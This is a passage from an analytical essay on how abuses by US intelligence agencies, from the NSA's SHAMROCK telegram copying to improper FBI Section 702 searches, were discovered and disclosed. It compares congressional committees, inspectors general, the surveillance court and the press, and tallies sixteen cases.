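Unlike a reporter, a congressional committee can subpoena documents and make witnesses testify under oath. Snider questioned executives from all three telegraph companies. RCA's executive said the Army had asked for help and he had needed no other reason. ITT's witness came with a group of lawyers who objected to every question until Snider threatened to bring in a senator to overrule them. All the witnesses swore that they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, and none of the companies could find a written record of the arrangement.

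The documents were more revealing. In March 1976 the Defense Department told Snider that a junior NSA employee had come across a file on SHAMROCK. According to its memoranda, in 1945 the companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, and ITT had at first flatly refused. The previous autumn, the NSA had assured the committee that it had examined all its papers on SHAMROCK. Snider found the timing "highly suspicious", but the committee was about to dissolve, so he had no time to investigate.

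Justice Department lawyers ran into the same difficulty in a secret criminal inquiry that grew out of the Rockefeller Commission's report. In a file Bamford later obtained, they complained that one had to "ask the right question to elicit the right answer or document". They identified 23 categories of questionable eavesdropping but prosecuted nobody.

Records published by the National Security Archive (2015) show how the committee had to bargain with the White House and the CIA. Colby agreed to release CIA employees from their secrecy oaths when they talked to the committee, and Church's investigators signed secrecy agreements in return. When Church sent Colby a list of the documents he wanted, a White House official marked which ones the CIA could supply and refused 11 of the 20 special studies Church had requested. Investigators could read some files only at the agency, and for others they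 got summaries written by officials.

The House had its own inquiry, which Otis Pike of New York took over after Lucien Nedzi stepped aside. It examined how well the agencies did their work as well as whether they had broken the law, and its relations with them were worse than the Senate inquiry's. In September 1975 the Pike Committee published a CIA report on the 1973 Middle East war over the agencies' objections. According to NSA's *The Time of Investigations, Part 2 of 2*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was furious about four words, "and greater communications security", which he thought revealed American eavesdropping in the region. President Ford temporarily cut off the committee's access.

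The Pike Committee voted in January 1976 to publish its final report, but the House blocked publication. CBS reporter Daniel Schorr had a copy. As he explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Daniel Schorr* (1977), he concluded that CBS would not use it and gave it to the *Village Voice*, a choice he later called his first "mistake". The public therefore learned of the committee's findings through a leak.

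President Ford telephoned the Church Committee's members, and Attorney General Edward Levi came in person, to ask them not to publish the report on SHAMROCK. Snider privately agreed with part of Levi's case, since he had recommended leaving out the companies' names, but the senators voted, largely along party lines, to publish everything. On 6 November 1975 Church read the report aloud beside a witness table that was empty because the administration would not send anyone. More than twenty years later, Snider knew of no other committee that had published information over a president's objection that it was classified.

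### "Like assassinations!"

The public learned of the CIA's plots to kill foreign leaders because of an indiscreet remark by President Ford. At a White House lunch on 16 January 1975, Ford told the publisher and editors of the *New York Times* that the intelligence files held things that would blacken the reputation of every president since Truman. According to History News Network, an editor asked, "Like what?" and Ford answered, "Like assassinations!" He quickly added that this was off the record. Clifton Daniel, one of the guests, wrote on the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library that he and the publisher had agreed that the remark was off the record.

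The *Times* kept the secret, but Schorr, who had not promised to keep it, heard about it too. He got Colby to confirm the story and broadcast it on CBS at the end of February. Schorr wrote in *The Demise of 'Off the Record'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, that the broadcast led to the Senate investigation. The Senate had voted for one a month earlier, but he did make assassination a subject that the investigators could not avoid.

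In March 1967 the columnist Drew Pearson wrote that the CIA had tried to use the Mafia to kill Fidel Castro. President Johnson asked Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, whether it was true, and Helms ordered an internal study. According to the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), Helms had the working papers destroyed but kept the study, which gave the Senate's investigators useful leads eight years later.

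They also inherited the work of the Rockefeller Commission. Vice President Rockefeller had tried to keep assassination out of the inquiry, but his fellow commissioners, including Ronald Reagan, outvoted him, and the staff wrote an 86-page section on the plots. The National Security Archive's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report* (2016) describes how the White House removed the whole section in an edit led by Richard Cheney, the deputy chief of staff. But reporters kept asking about the plots, and Ford turned the material over to the Church Committee, so the findings the White House had tried to bury ended up helping a committee it had much less power over.

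The Senate committee mainly added evidence. It took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses and obtained raw files from the CIA, the White House and three presidential libraries. It found that CIA officers had plotted to kill Castro from 1960 to 1965, partly through American gangsters, and in 1960 had sent poison to the Congo for use against its former prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. The committee also examined the deaths of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile.

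Some of the committee's conclusions favored the CIA. Schorr had reported that Ford feared the investigation would reveal a CIA role in killing three foreign leaders, and Helms once shouted "Killer Schorr!" at him in a corridor. The committee found that no foreign leader had died from a plot that American officials had started. Castro survived, and Congolese rivals killed Lumumba. Americans had encouraged or known of the coup plots that led to the deaths of the other three leaders it investigated, a lesser but still serious charge.

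Even with subpoena power, the committee could not establish whether any president had ordered the killings. Officials had discussed covert action in deliberately vague terms so that presidents could deny knowing about it, and several of those who might have explained what they meant were dead.

Ford also tried to stop the Church Committee's report on assassination plots. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the memorandum on which he checked the option "that no report be published". Church refused to withhold the report, and the committee released it on 20 November 1975. Three months later, Ford signed an executive order that banned political assassination.

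### The campaign against Martin Luther King

According to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*, the FBI opened its major investigation of King in October 1962 because it suspected that two of his associates were Communists. Over the following years it tapped his telephones and bugged his hotel rooms. In November 1964 it mailed him a tape of the recordings with an anonymous letter saying that there was "only one thing left for you to do" and that he had 34 days to do it. King took this as an invitation to kill himself and guessed that the FBI had sent it.

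King was the first to discover that the FBI was working against him, but he could not prove it. Part of the story became public before Congress investigated. In 1969 an FBI agent testified in a court case about wiretaps on King, and the COINTELPRO papers that came out in the early 1970s showed that the FBI had targeted his organization. The letter and the scale of the FBI's effort to destroy him remained secret.

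The Church Committee could demand the documents. Correspondence in the FBI's files (1975) shows that the committee asked for records on King on 6 October and set a deadline of 17 October. *Intelligence Activities* (1975) records the committee's hearing on 18 November, where its chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, said the FBI's seven-year investigation of King was tougher than any other the staff had seen. The FBI had planned to choose a new leader for black Americans after deposing King.

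Investigators also reported finding a draft of the letter in the files of William Sullivan, the FBI's former intelligence chief. His personal responsibility stayed in dispute because he maintained that someone had planted the draft there, as Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?* notes. The Church Committee concluded that the FBI's tactics against King "violated the law and fundamental human decency".

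The historian David Garrow was less impressed. In *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr*, he acknowledges that the Senate committee and a later House inquiry into King's assassination revealed a great deal. But he found that neither they nor two Justice Department reviews had seriously tried to explain why the FBI hated King so much. He worked out his own answer from records requests and interviews with former officials. His complaint is fair, though the Senate committee was mainly trying to establish what the FBI had done, so that Congress could write rules for it. Garrow could also build on documents that the two committees had already managed to obtain.

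### The interrogation study

The committees of 1975 were temporary, but the study of the CIA's secret prisons was the work of the permanent Senate intelligence committee.

On 6 December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Officers had made the tapes in 2002, and the head of the agency's clandestine service had them destroyed in November 2005, a week after the *Washington Post* exposed the agency's secret prisons. The CIA had told the leaders of the House intelligence committee about the tapes in February 2003, and the committee's senior Democrat, Jane Harman, had written a classified letter advising against destroying them.

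Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the Senate committee that losing the tapes mattered little because officers had described the sessions in written cables. He offered to let the committee's staff read the cables. Two staff members spent about a year reading them, and in early 2009 they reported that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told the committee. In March the committee voted 14–1 to study the whole program.

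The staff collected more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. They had to work in a building the CIA controlled, where contractors checked each document before handing it over. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairwoman, told the Senate in 2014 that about 900 documents had vanished from the staff's computers there. CIA employees also searched the part of the computer network set aside for the committee, and the agency's director later apologized. The National Security Archive compares the dispute with the obstruction Church faced forty years earlier.

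The Senate Intelligence Committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation program in December 2012, and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The committee counted 119 CIA prisoners, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. Its staff checked the twenty examples that the CIA had cited most often as proof that harsh interrogation had stopped attacks or led to captures, and judged every one wrong in some fundamental respect. They also concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

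In its written response, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had supervised them badly and had held some people it should not have. It denied systematically misleading anyone. It also insisted that prisoners had provided valuable information after harsh interrogation, but conceded that nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same information. Most of the committee's Republicans, who had withdrawn from the study in 2009, filed a long dissent.

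Their best objection was that the staff had interviewed none of the CIA officers involved. The officers had good reason not to talk while the Justice Department had a criminal investigation open, which was most of that time, but the investigation closed in August 2012, before the committee approved the report. The staff relied instead on earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The lack of new interviews weakens the report where it implies that officers lied, since people can pass on false information that they believe. It matters much less for the comparison between what the cables recorded at the time and what the CIA later told Congress.

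Through that comparison, the committee found out for itself that it had been getting false information for years. Reporters had already revealed the prisons, several of the methods and the destruction of the tapes, but no leaker could have given them six million pages to check against the CIA's claims. The committee began looking only after a newspaper prompted it to.

### Second, but more complete

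Congress usually seems to have followed the press and then produced the fullest account. The press told the public about all these matters before Congress did, even SHAMROCK, where the committee's own staff probably supplied the news. It is less clear that the press learned of the abuses first. Fenn and Snider knew about the telegrams before any newspaper reported on them, and a few legislators had known about the telegraph companies or the interrogations years before the investigations began.

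The claim that Congress produced the fullest account is stronger, but only if it means the fullest so far. The CIA and the White House chose much of what Church's staff could read, Garrow answered a question about King that two committees had left open, and most of the interrogation report is still classified. Congress was thorough largely because it was the only outsider that could demand the files. It therefore deserves less credit for its thoroughness, but this is also a good reason to give a committee such powers.

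A greater weakness was that, except for the eavesdropping that Bamford reported, Congress described the abuses too late to stop them. By the time it reported on them, the NSA had ended its watch list and stopped copying telegrams, King had been dead for seven years, and the CIA's prisons had closed.

### What the next Congress plans

Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027. A week after the midterm elections, he told Reuters that he would investigate the Trump administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. One focus will be what he calls retaliatory firings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Those fired include at least two analysts who had worked on an assessment that contradicted the White House's policy on Venezuela. Himes also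 wants to know whether analysts now avoid controversial subjects to protect their jobs. He did not say how the investigations would proceed.

Much of this is already public, so the committee will again start from what reporters have published. It also has some evidence of its own. Himes has read a legally required internal survey that he says shows intelligence employees had begun to feel real political pressure in 2025, and he is trying to get other internal reports declassified. None of these plans concerns a secret program that may have broken the law. If there is one, the committee will probably need an insider to point it out, as Bamford did in 1975. The people best placed to do that have just seen their colleagues lose their jobs.

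## What inspectors general, compliance offices and the surveillance court found

Congressional investigators usually needed someone to tell them where to look. Inspectors general and compliance staff already have access to the files, so they should be better able to find abuses on their own. They have sometimes done so, and their findings are the strongest evidence against the claim that formal oversight is rarely the first to discover abuses.

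### The FBI's letters

The best example concerns national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from phone companies, internet providers, banks and credit agencies without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to issue. The FBI no longer had to show that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent, only that they were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage, and the heads of all 56 field offices could now sign the letters. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004.

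When Congress renewed the act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) to study the letters, including any "improper or illegal use", by a set deadline. DOJ OIG responded with its *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007). The law required the first report to cover only 2003 and 2004, but the inspectors added 2005.

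In *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), Inspector General Glenn Fine told the House Judiciary Committee that his staff had visited four field offices and pulled 77 case files, some of which filled 20 or 30 boxes. They checked the 293 letters in those files and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had never reported. In three years the entire FBI had identified only 26, and had reported 19 of those to the Intelligence Oversight Board. The inspectors also found about 17 percent more letters in the files than in the FBI's database, so the figures the FBI had been sending to Congress were too low.

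Inspectors found a worse problem at FBI headquarters, where a counterterrorism unit had used more than 700 "exigent letters" to obtain phone records from 2003 to 2005. In these letters, the unit claimed there was an emergency and told the phone companies that subpoenas were on the way. Sometimes there was no emergency, and the FBI had not requested the subpoenas. The people who signed the letters had no authority to issue national security letters. The FBI often issued a national security letter many months later to "cover" the records it already had.

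DOJ OIG published the report on 9 March 2007, the day it was due, with few deletions. Detection took about four years, measured from the first exigent letters that the inspectors counted. Here a formal overseer both informed the public and wrote the full account.

It is less certain that Fine's office was the first to learn of the problem. The report describes attempts by the FBI's own lawyers to bring the unit's practice into line with the law. The record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing that month, *Inspector General's Independent Report on the FBI's Use of National Security Letters*, includes a *New York Times* article headlined "Official Alerted F.B.I. to Rules Abuse 2 Year Ago, Lawyer Says". Those warnings apparently stayed inside the FBI, so Fine's staff were probably the first outsiders to know.

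Fine found no deliberate violations. He blamed carelessness, confusion and poor training, and thought that in most cases the FBI could have obtained the same records properly. This makes the abuse less serious than COINTELPRO and helps to explain why auditors could find it, since people who don't think they are doing anything wrong leave the paperwork in the file.

### Carter Page and the other applications

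In October 2016 the surveillance court allowed the FBI to eavesdrop on Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom agents suspected of working for Russia. The FBI had the order renewed three times. Its applications relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had paid for.

In February 2018 Republicans on the House intelligence committee publicly accused the FBI of misleading the court, and the committee's Democrats published a rebuttal. In March Michael Horowitz, who had succeeded Fine as inspector general, announced a review at the request of the attorney general and members of Congress. The first detailed public allegation therefore came from members of a formal oversight body, but they made it during a partisan fight, and few people outside their party took it on trust.

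DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), which covers applications made under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, draws on more than a million documents and over 170 interviews. Horowitz's staff found that FBI agents had failed to tell Justice Department officials about information that undercut the case against Page. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications*, an NPR story, puts the total at 17 significant errors or omissions. But the reviewers concluded that the FBI had adequate grounds to open the wider investigation of the campaign, and they found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced that decision. Two witnesses refused to be interviewed, and Horowitz could not compel them, as a congressional committee could have. DOJ OIG released the review on 9 December 2019, just over three years after the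 first application.

Horowitz began an audit that same month to find out whether the Page case was unusual. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual statement in a surveillance application. It adopted the rule after the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reports on 29 applications that the auditors picked from more than 700 submitted by eight field offices. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application.

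FBI and Justice Department lawyers had already listed about 390 problems in 42 applications from the same offices, even though the offices knew in advance which applications the lawyers would check and had time to gather support for them. Nobody at FBI headquarters had combined the results to see whether the Woods rule was working.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting Extension of Time* (2020) states that on 3 April the court ordered the government to act on the memorandum, which Horowitz had issued on 30 March. The final results were less alarming than the first ones. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the government admitted 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of the errors material. In another 209 instances, the FBI eventually found support outside the Woods file. An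 FBI inventory also showed that at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications had missing or incomplete files.

Four material errors in 29 applications is a much better record than 20 problems in each. But the auditors checked only whether the files supported what agents had written, not whether agents had left out relevant facts. Such omissions were a large part of what went wrong in Page's case, so the audit cannot show that his case was exceptional.

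### The interrogation review

The CIA inspector general's office learned about the agency's secret prisons in November 2002, when the head of the operations directorate, which ran them, told it that the agency was holding and interrogating terrorism suspects abroad. In January 2003 he passed on an allegation that officers had used unauthorized methods on one prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked for an investigation. The office separately heard that some employees thought activities at one site might violate human rights. It began a broad review that month, according to CIA OIG's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004).

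By then the CIA had held its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, for about ten months, and in the fall it had briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on the harsh methods. So the inspector general did not uncover the program, but his staff discovered a good deal about it that its managers had not told them.

In late 2002, a CIA lawyer watched videotapes of interrogations, which the agency later destroyed, and reported that they matched the written record and the Justice Department's legal guidance. The inspector general's staff watched the tapes in May 2003 and compared them with logs and cables. They counted 83 uses of the waterboard, a technique in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. Eleven tapes were blank, and the recordings missed a 21-hour period that included two waterboard sessions. The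 Justice Department had approved a method using small amounts of water, but the tapes showed an interrogator continuously pouring large volumes. One interrogator explained that the CIA's version was different because it was "for real".

The lawyer and the inspectors reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence, which is a good reason to have an overseer outside the program's chain of command.

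The reviewers found other unauthorized acts. The Torture Database's *Special Review* lists mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, and the death of a prisoner after four days of detention and brutal interrogation. The reviewers finished their report on 7 May 2004. CIA OIG's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004) records that the office sent a copy ten days later to the chairman of the Intelligence Oversight Board, who had asked for it. In June the CIA's director suspended the harsh techniques, but the agency resumed most of them within weeks.

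A reasonably full version of the CIA inspector general's May 2004 review did not become public until 24 August 2009, when it was released through a records lawsuit (ACLU, *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, 2009). More was released in 2016, including details about psychologists who worked as interrogators and about the use of cold water (Document Afterlives, *CIA OIG Special Review*). The inspector general had documented the worst of these practices eighteen months before the *Washington Post* described the prisons, but hardly anyone outside the government knew that.

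### What the government told the surveillance court

The surveillance court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, mainly on the condition that analysts search them only for numbers they had specific, reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. At a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers and the agency discussed an "alert list" that the NSA used to scan new records as they arrived. U.S. government (2009), a memorandum to the court, describes the meeting and the lawyers' follow-up questions. Six days after the briefing, the government reported a problem to the court.

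Judge Reggie Walton demanded an explanation and described what he had learned in an order of 2 March (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the alert list that January met the court's standard. The NSA had broken the rule every day since the court first approved the program in May 2006. It had also repeatedly told the court that all the foreign numbers on the list met the standard.

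The NSA said that some staff had thought the rule applied only to "archived" data, which Walton wrote "strains credulity". The rest of its explanation is more believable and more worrying. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer sent colleagues a draft of a report to the court and asked them to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the mistake. The NSA admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. If that is right, a judge could have questioned honest officials at length without learning what the system did.

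Among other violations, 31 analysts had searched the phone records over five days in April 2008 without realizing it, using 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. Walton concluded that the privacy rules had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's permission for searches, except in emergencies. The public saw his order more than four years later, in September 2013, after Snowden's leaks and lawsuits by civil liberties groups.

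In May 2011 government lawyers told the court that the NSA was copying internet traffic from cables in the United States and picking up bundles of messages that included some sent only between Americans. Gellman (2013), in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, reports that the NSA had used the method for many months before the court learned of it. NSA lawyers said filtering out the Americans' messages was not feasible. In October 2011 the court ruled the method unconstitutional and told the NSA to add privacy protections or stop. The opinion became public 22 months later.

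The court learned of both violations from the Justice Department rather than discovering them itself. The department's lawyers are outside the NSA but represent it in court, so they don't fit neatly into either formal oversight or internal review. The court did act once it knew, and Walton was much less willing than Lucien Nedzi had been in 1973 to accept an agency's assurance that the trouble was over.

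Justice Department lawyers also audit how the FBI searches messages that the NSA collects under Section 702, a 2008 law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. These include many messages to and from Americans. FBI staff may search them for an American's name only if they reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A surveillance court opinion from April 2022, released by the government in May 2023, described more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested in the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the auditors thought only eight of the names had enough of a foreign connection to justify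 a search.

The FBI had changed its search system before the opinion came out, and the opinion became public without a leak. Since 2015 the law has required the government to review the court's important opinions for release. That law was a response to Snowden's leak, which therefore probably helped make this opinion public.

### Twelve people who were caught

Most of these cases involved offices that had misunderstood or ignored a rule. There is much less evidence on how agencies catch individuals who knowingly misuse their access. The best source is a letter from the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard. Senator Charles Grassley requested it on 27 August 2013 after reading media reports of deliberate abuse at the agency (River Cities' Reader, 2013), and Ellard answered two weeks later. The letter lists 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003, eight of which involved employees looking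 up a spouse or a current or former lover (NSA OIG, 2013).

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time from misuse to detection, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 | From less than a year to seven years |
| Audit of search records | 4 | Four days in one case, the same year in the others |
| NSA compliance office | 1 | About a year at most |
| Tip from another employee | 1 | About five years |
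| Not stated | 1 | Unknown |

The Center for Public Integrity counted only two cases that an audit or other internal check had clearly found. That count is too low, because Ellard attributes four cases to audits and a fifth to the compliance office.

Auditing appears to have improved over time. Ellard does not attribute the discovery of any of the five cases in which the misuse clearly began before 2005 to an audit. Audits or the compliance office caught five of the six that began in 2005 or later. In one of those five, a member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system, and auditors noticed within four days.

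Two of the older cases went undetected for years. One employee listened to women's phone calls from about 1998 to 2003, until one of the women grew suspicious and told a colleague. Another confessed in 2011, with a polygraph test approaching, to a search he had made in 2004. The letter would not include people who lied well or left before their next test, so its count of 12 is a minimum. Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them. AP's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) exaggerates when it reports that workers could retire before being punished in "nearly every case".

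Accidental violations were far more common. The NSA's internal audit of May 2012 counted 2,776 incidents in the preceding year. Most were unintentional, and about one in ten was a typing error. Gellman describes a programming error in 2008 that confused Washington's area code, 202, with 20, the international code for Egypt, and caused the NSA to intercept a "large number" of calls from Washington. The agency decided it did not have to report this to anyone.

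The audit covered only NSA offices in and around Washington, and officials told Gellman that the figure would have been substantially higher if it had included the others. A senior NSA official replied, reasonably, that the number looks different as a share of everything the agency does in a day. The rise in incidents during 2011 and early 2012 may also partly reflect better detection, since the NSA had quadrupled its oversight staff after the violations of 2009, but the count alone doesn't show how much.

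Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, did not receive the audit until the *Post* asked her staff about it in 2013, more than a year after the NSA wrote it. She then said that the committee "can and should do more to independently verify" what the NSA told it. Members of Congress could read a fuller version of the administration's twice-yearly compliance reports, but only in a secure room and without taking notes. Fewer than one in ten members had an aide with the clearance to help them understand it.

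The NSA also sent quarterly reports to the Intelligence Oversight Board. In the covering memorandum for the summer of 2012, *Report to the Intelligence Oversight Board on NSA Activities*, Ellard and De state that they had no reason to believe the agency had done anything unlawful, except for what they had already reported or described in an enclosure. The board, like the committees, depended largely on the agency to decide what the reports should include.

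### Programs that the top had approved

The CIA's inspector general twice reviewed its mail-opening program, but neither review led the agency to stop. For twenty years the CIA opened letters between Americans and the Soviet Union, though opening other people's mail was a federal crime. In 1961 the inspector general's staff doubted that the program was producing much of value, but they recommended preparing a cover story in case the public found out. In 1969 they suggested giving the work to the FBI or ending it. The program continued until February 1973, when the chief postal inspector, a former CIA officer, refused to keep cooperating without higher-level approval.

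The reviewers must have seen the abuse, since the whole program consisted of it. But they treated the program as a decision the agency's leaders had made, and asked whether the staff were carrying it out well. The office's lack of independence before 1989 does not fully explain this, because inspectors general with much stronger legal protection, and the surveillance court, have since had a milder form of the same problem.

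In the interrogation review, the inspector general's staff judged the CIA's officers mainly against the list of techniques that the Justice Department had approved. At the sites holding the most important prisoners, they reported "few instances of deviations from approved procedures", apart from the waterboard and one other notable exception. They warned that the program departed sharply from earlier policy and could lead to serious legal trouble, but they did not declare the approved techniques unlawful. Walton similarly enforced his court's rules but left in place the interpretation of the Patriot Act that allowed the collection. An appeals court later rejected that interpretation.

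When the attorney general's lawyers have declared a program legal, their opinion usually becomes the standard by which an inspector general judges it. An inspector general who disagrees has to argue the law with the government's chief legal adviser. Managers can also keep a program secret from the inspector general. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the warrantless wiretapping until August 2002, ten months after President Bush authorized it.

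So these offices have done best at finding rule-breaking inside programs that the government publicly acknowledges. The national security letters and the surveillance applications both rested on published laws, and everyone agreed on what the rules were. The pattern has exceptions. The court's 2011 ruling addressed whether the collection itself was legal, and in March 2004 Justice Department lawyers forced a president to change a program he had approved. In both cases, the objection came from lawyers or judges whose job, unlike an auditor's, was to decide what the law meant.

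### Findings that stayed secret

Abuses also came to light much sooner when the program was already public. DOJ OIG published its reports on the letters and the surveillance applications as soon as they were ready. The CIA's review took more than five years to reach the public, and Walton's order took four and a half. Ellard's 12 cases came out only because a senator asked about them after the press had raised the subject.

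Some of the findings led to corrections even while they were secret. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed its software after the 2008 violations, and the surveillance court imposed tighter limits in 2009 without being prompted by press coverage.

Secrecy still kept voters uninformed when Congress renewed the NSA's power to collect phone records in 2010 and 2011, while Walton's order was classified. They could not object that the rules meant to protect them had failed for nearly three years, because they did not know the rules existed. A secret correction also depends on the overseer's persistence. The surveillance court had complained about inaccurate applications in 2000, and the FBI responded with the Woods files, but the public did not learn how badly that remedy was working until 2020.

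### The offices since 2025

President Trump began dismissing inspectors general four days after he returned to office in January 2025, removing about 17 in one night. He dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office can investigate the NSA, but not the Justice Department's, Horowitz, who left later that year to become the Federal Reserve's inspector general. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the January dismissals were illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but she declined to reinstate the officials. The administration also held up money for the council that coordinates the inspectors general, Newhouse reports. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found flaws in the system for overseeing the inspectors general themselves. *Undoing Accountability*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen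 in March 2026, describes the administration's conduct as a series of attacks on inspectors general.

Internal review has changed too. In May 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed the Office of Internal Auditing and moved its work to another division. The bureau had set up the office in 2020, after the Page review, to check how agents used foreign-intelligence surveillance. The FBI may still be doing the same checks there. But auditors outside the FBI found the improper searches made public in 2023 by going through the bureau's search records. Those audits require a department that wants the results and has the staff and time to get them.

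## Counting who came first, and what the counts can show

Anyone can attack or defend intelligence oversight by picking the right case. It looks useless in the case of the telegrams that the NSA copied for thirty years, and quite good in the case of the FBI's national security letters. Counting means both sides must use the same cases and the same rules. It can't settle the argument, because many of the relevant cases may still be secret, but it can show which claims about oversight are hard to defend.

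### Sixteen cases

The evidence shows fairly clearly when sixteen of the abuses began and who learned of them. The count omits the NSA employees who looked up former lovers, because they were acting for themselves, and the reported killings in North Korea, because nobody has yet established what happened. It also omits the FBI's investigation of CISPES, because it is hard to tell when it began and when it was first discovered.

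Companies and officials who took part in a program do not count as outsiders. If officials denied an early report and attention faded, the disclosure date is when a later report appeared that they could not dismiss. "Told" means the agency or the White House volunteered the information. A lag in parentheses is based on another reasonable choice of dates.

| Abuse | Began | First outsiders to learn | First to tell the public | Full account | Lag in years |
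|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA copying of telegrams | 1945 | Judiciary committee chairmen, 1948 (told) | New York newspapers, 1975 | Church Committee | 30 |
| CIA mail opening | about 1953 | Armed services committee leaders, 1973 (told) | *New York Times*, 1974 | Church Committee | over 20 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | House appropriations subcommittee, by about 1960 (told in part) | NBC, 1973 | Church Committee | 17 (15) |
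| CIA assassination plots | 1960 | Drew Pearson, by 1967 | CBS, 1975 | Church Committee | 15 (7) |
| FBI campaign against King | 1962 | King, 1964 | FBI agent's court testimony, 1969 | Church Committee | 7 (13) |
| Army surveillance of civilians | 1965 | Christopher Pyle, 1968 | Pyle, 1970 | Ervin's subcommittee | 5 (30) |
| CHAOS | 1967 | Armed services committee leaders, 1973 (told) | *New York Times*, 1974 | Church Committee | 7 |
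| NSA watch list | 1967 | Justice Department, 1973 | *New York Times*, 1975 | Church Committee | 8 (13) |
| Iran-contra | 1984 | Reporters, 1985 | Reporters, then *Al-Shiraa*, 1986 | Joint congressional committees | 2 (under 1) |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | A few overseers, by early 2002 (told) | *New York Times*, 2005 | Five inspectors general | 4 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | A few overseers, by 2006 (told) | *Guardian*, 2013 | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 12 (5) |
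| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | Intelligence committee leaders, 2002 (told) | *Washington Post*, 2005 | Senate intelligence committee | 3.5 (under 1) |
| FBI misuse of letters demanding records | 2003 | Justice Department inspector general, by 2007 | The same office, 2007 | The same office | 4 |
| Breaches of the phone-record rules | 2006 | Justice Department lawyers, 2009 | Government release of a court order, 2013 | Surveillance court | 7 |
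| Carter Page applications | 2016 | House intelligence committee, by 2018 | The committee's Republicans, 2018 | Justice Department inspector general | 1 (3) |
| Improper FBI searches of intercepted messages | about 2020 | Justice Department auditors, by 2022 | Government release of a court opinion, 2023 | Surveillance court | 3 |

Unsurprisingly, official bodies wrote all sixteen full accounts, since hardly anyone else could get the files. Five inspectors general jointly wrote the one on the wiretapping in 2009, and the privacy board wrote the one on the phone records in 2014.

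The results on who came first are more mixed. The tally below separates the eight abuses that became public before 1976 from the eight that became public later. An overseer counts as acting first if it opened an inquiry or imposed a limit before the public knew about the abuse. The ranges show how much each number changes if the doubtful cases are classified the other way.

| Formal overseers were the first outsiders to | Public before 1976 (8 cases) | Public after 1976 (8 cases) |
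|---|---|---|
| learn of the abuse by any route | 4 (range 3–5) | 5 (range 5–7) |
| learn of it without the agency volunteering it | 0 (range 0–2) | 2 (range 2–5) |
| tell the public | 0 (range 0–2) | 3 (range 2–4) |
| act on it | 1 (range 0–2) | 5 (range 3–6) |

Overseers were the first outsiders to learn of the abuse in nine of the sixteen cases, but in seven of those nine the agency or the White House had told them. They uncovered only two abuses by themselves, and they were the first to tell the public about three. The claim that overseers rarely came first is therefore false for learning of abuses, but it holds for uncovering them and for telling the public. It is hard to defend for acting on them, at least after 1976, since overseers took some step before the public knew in five of the eight later cases.

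### How much the coding matters

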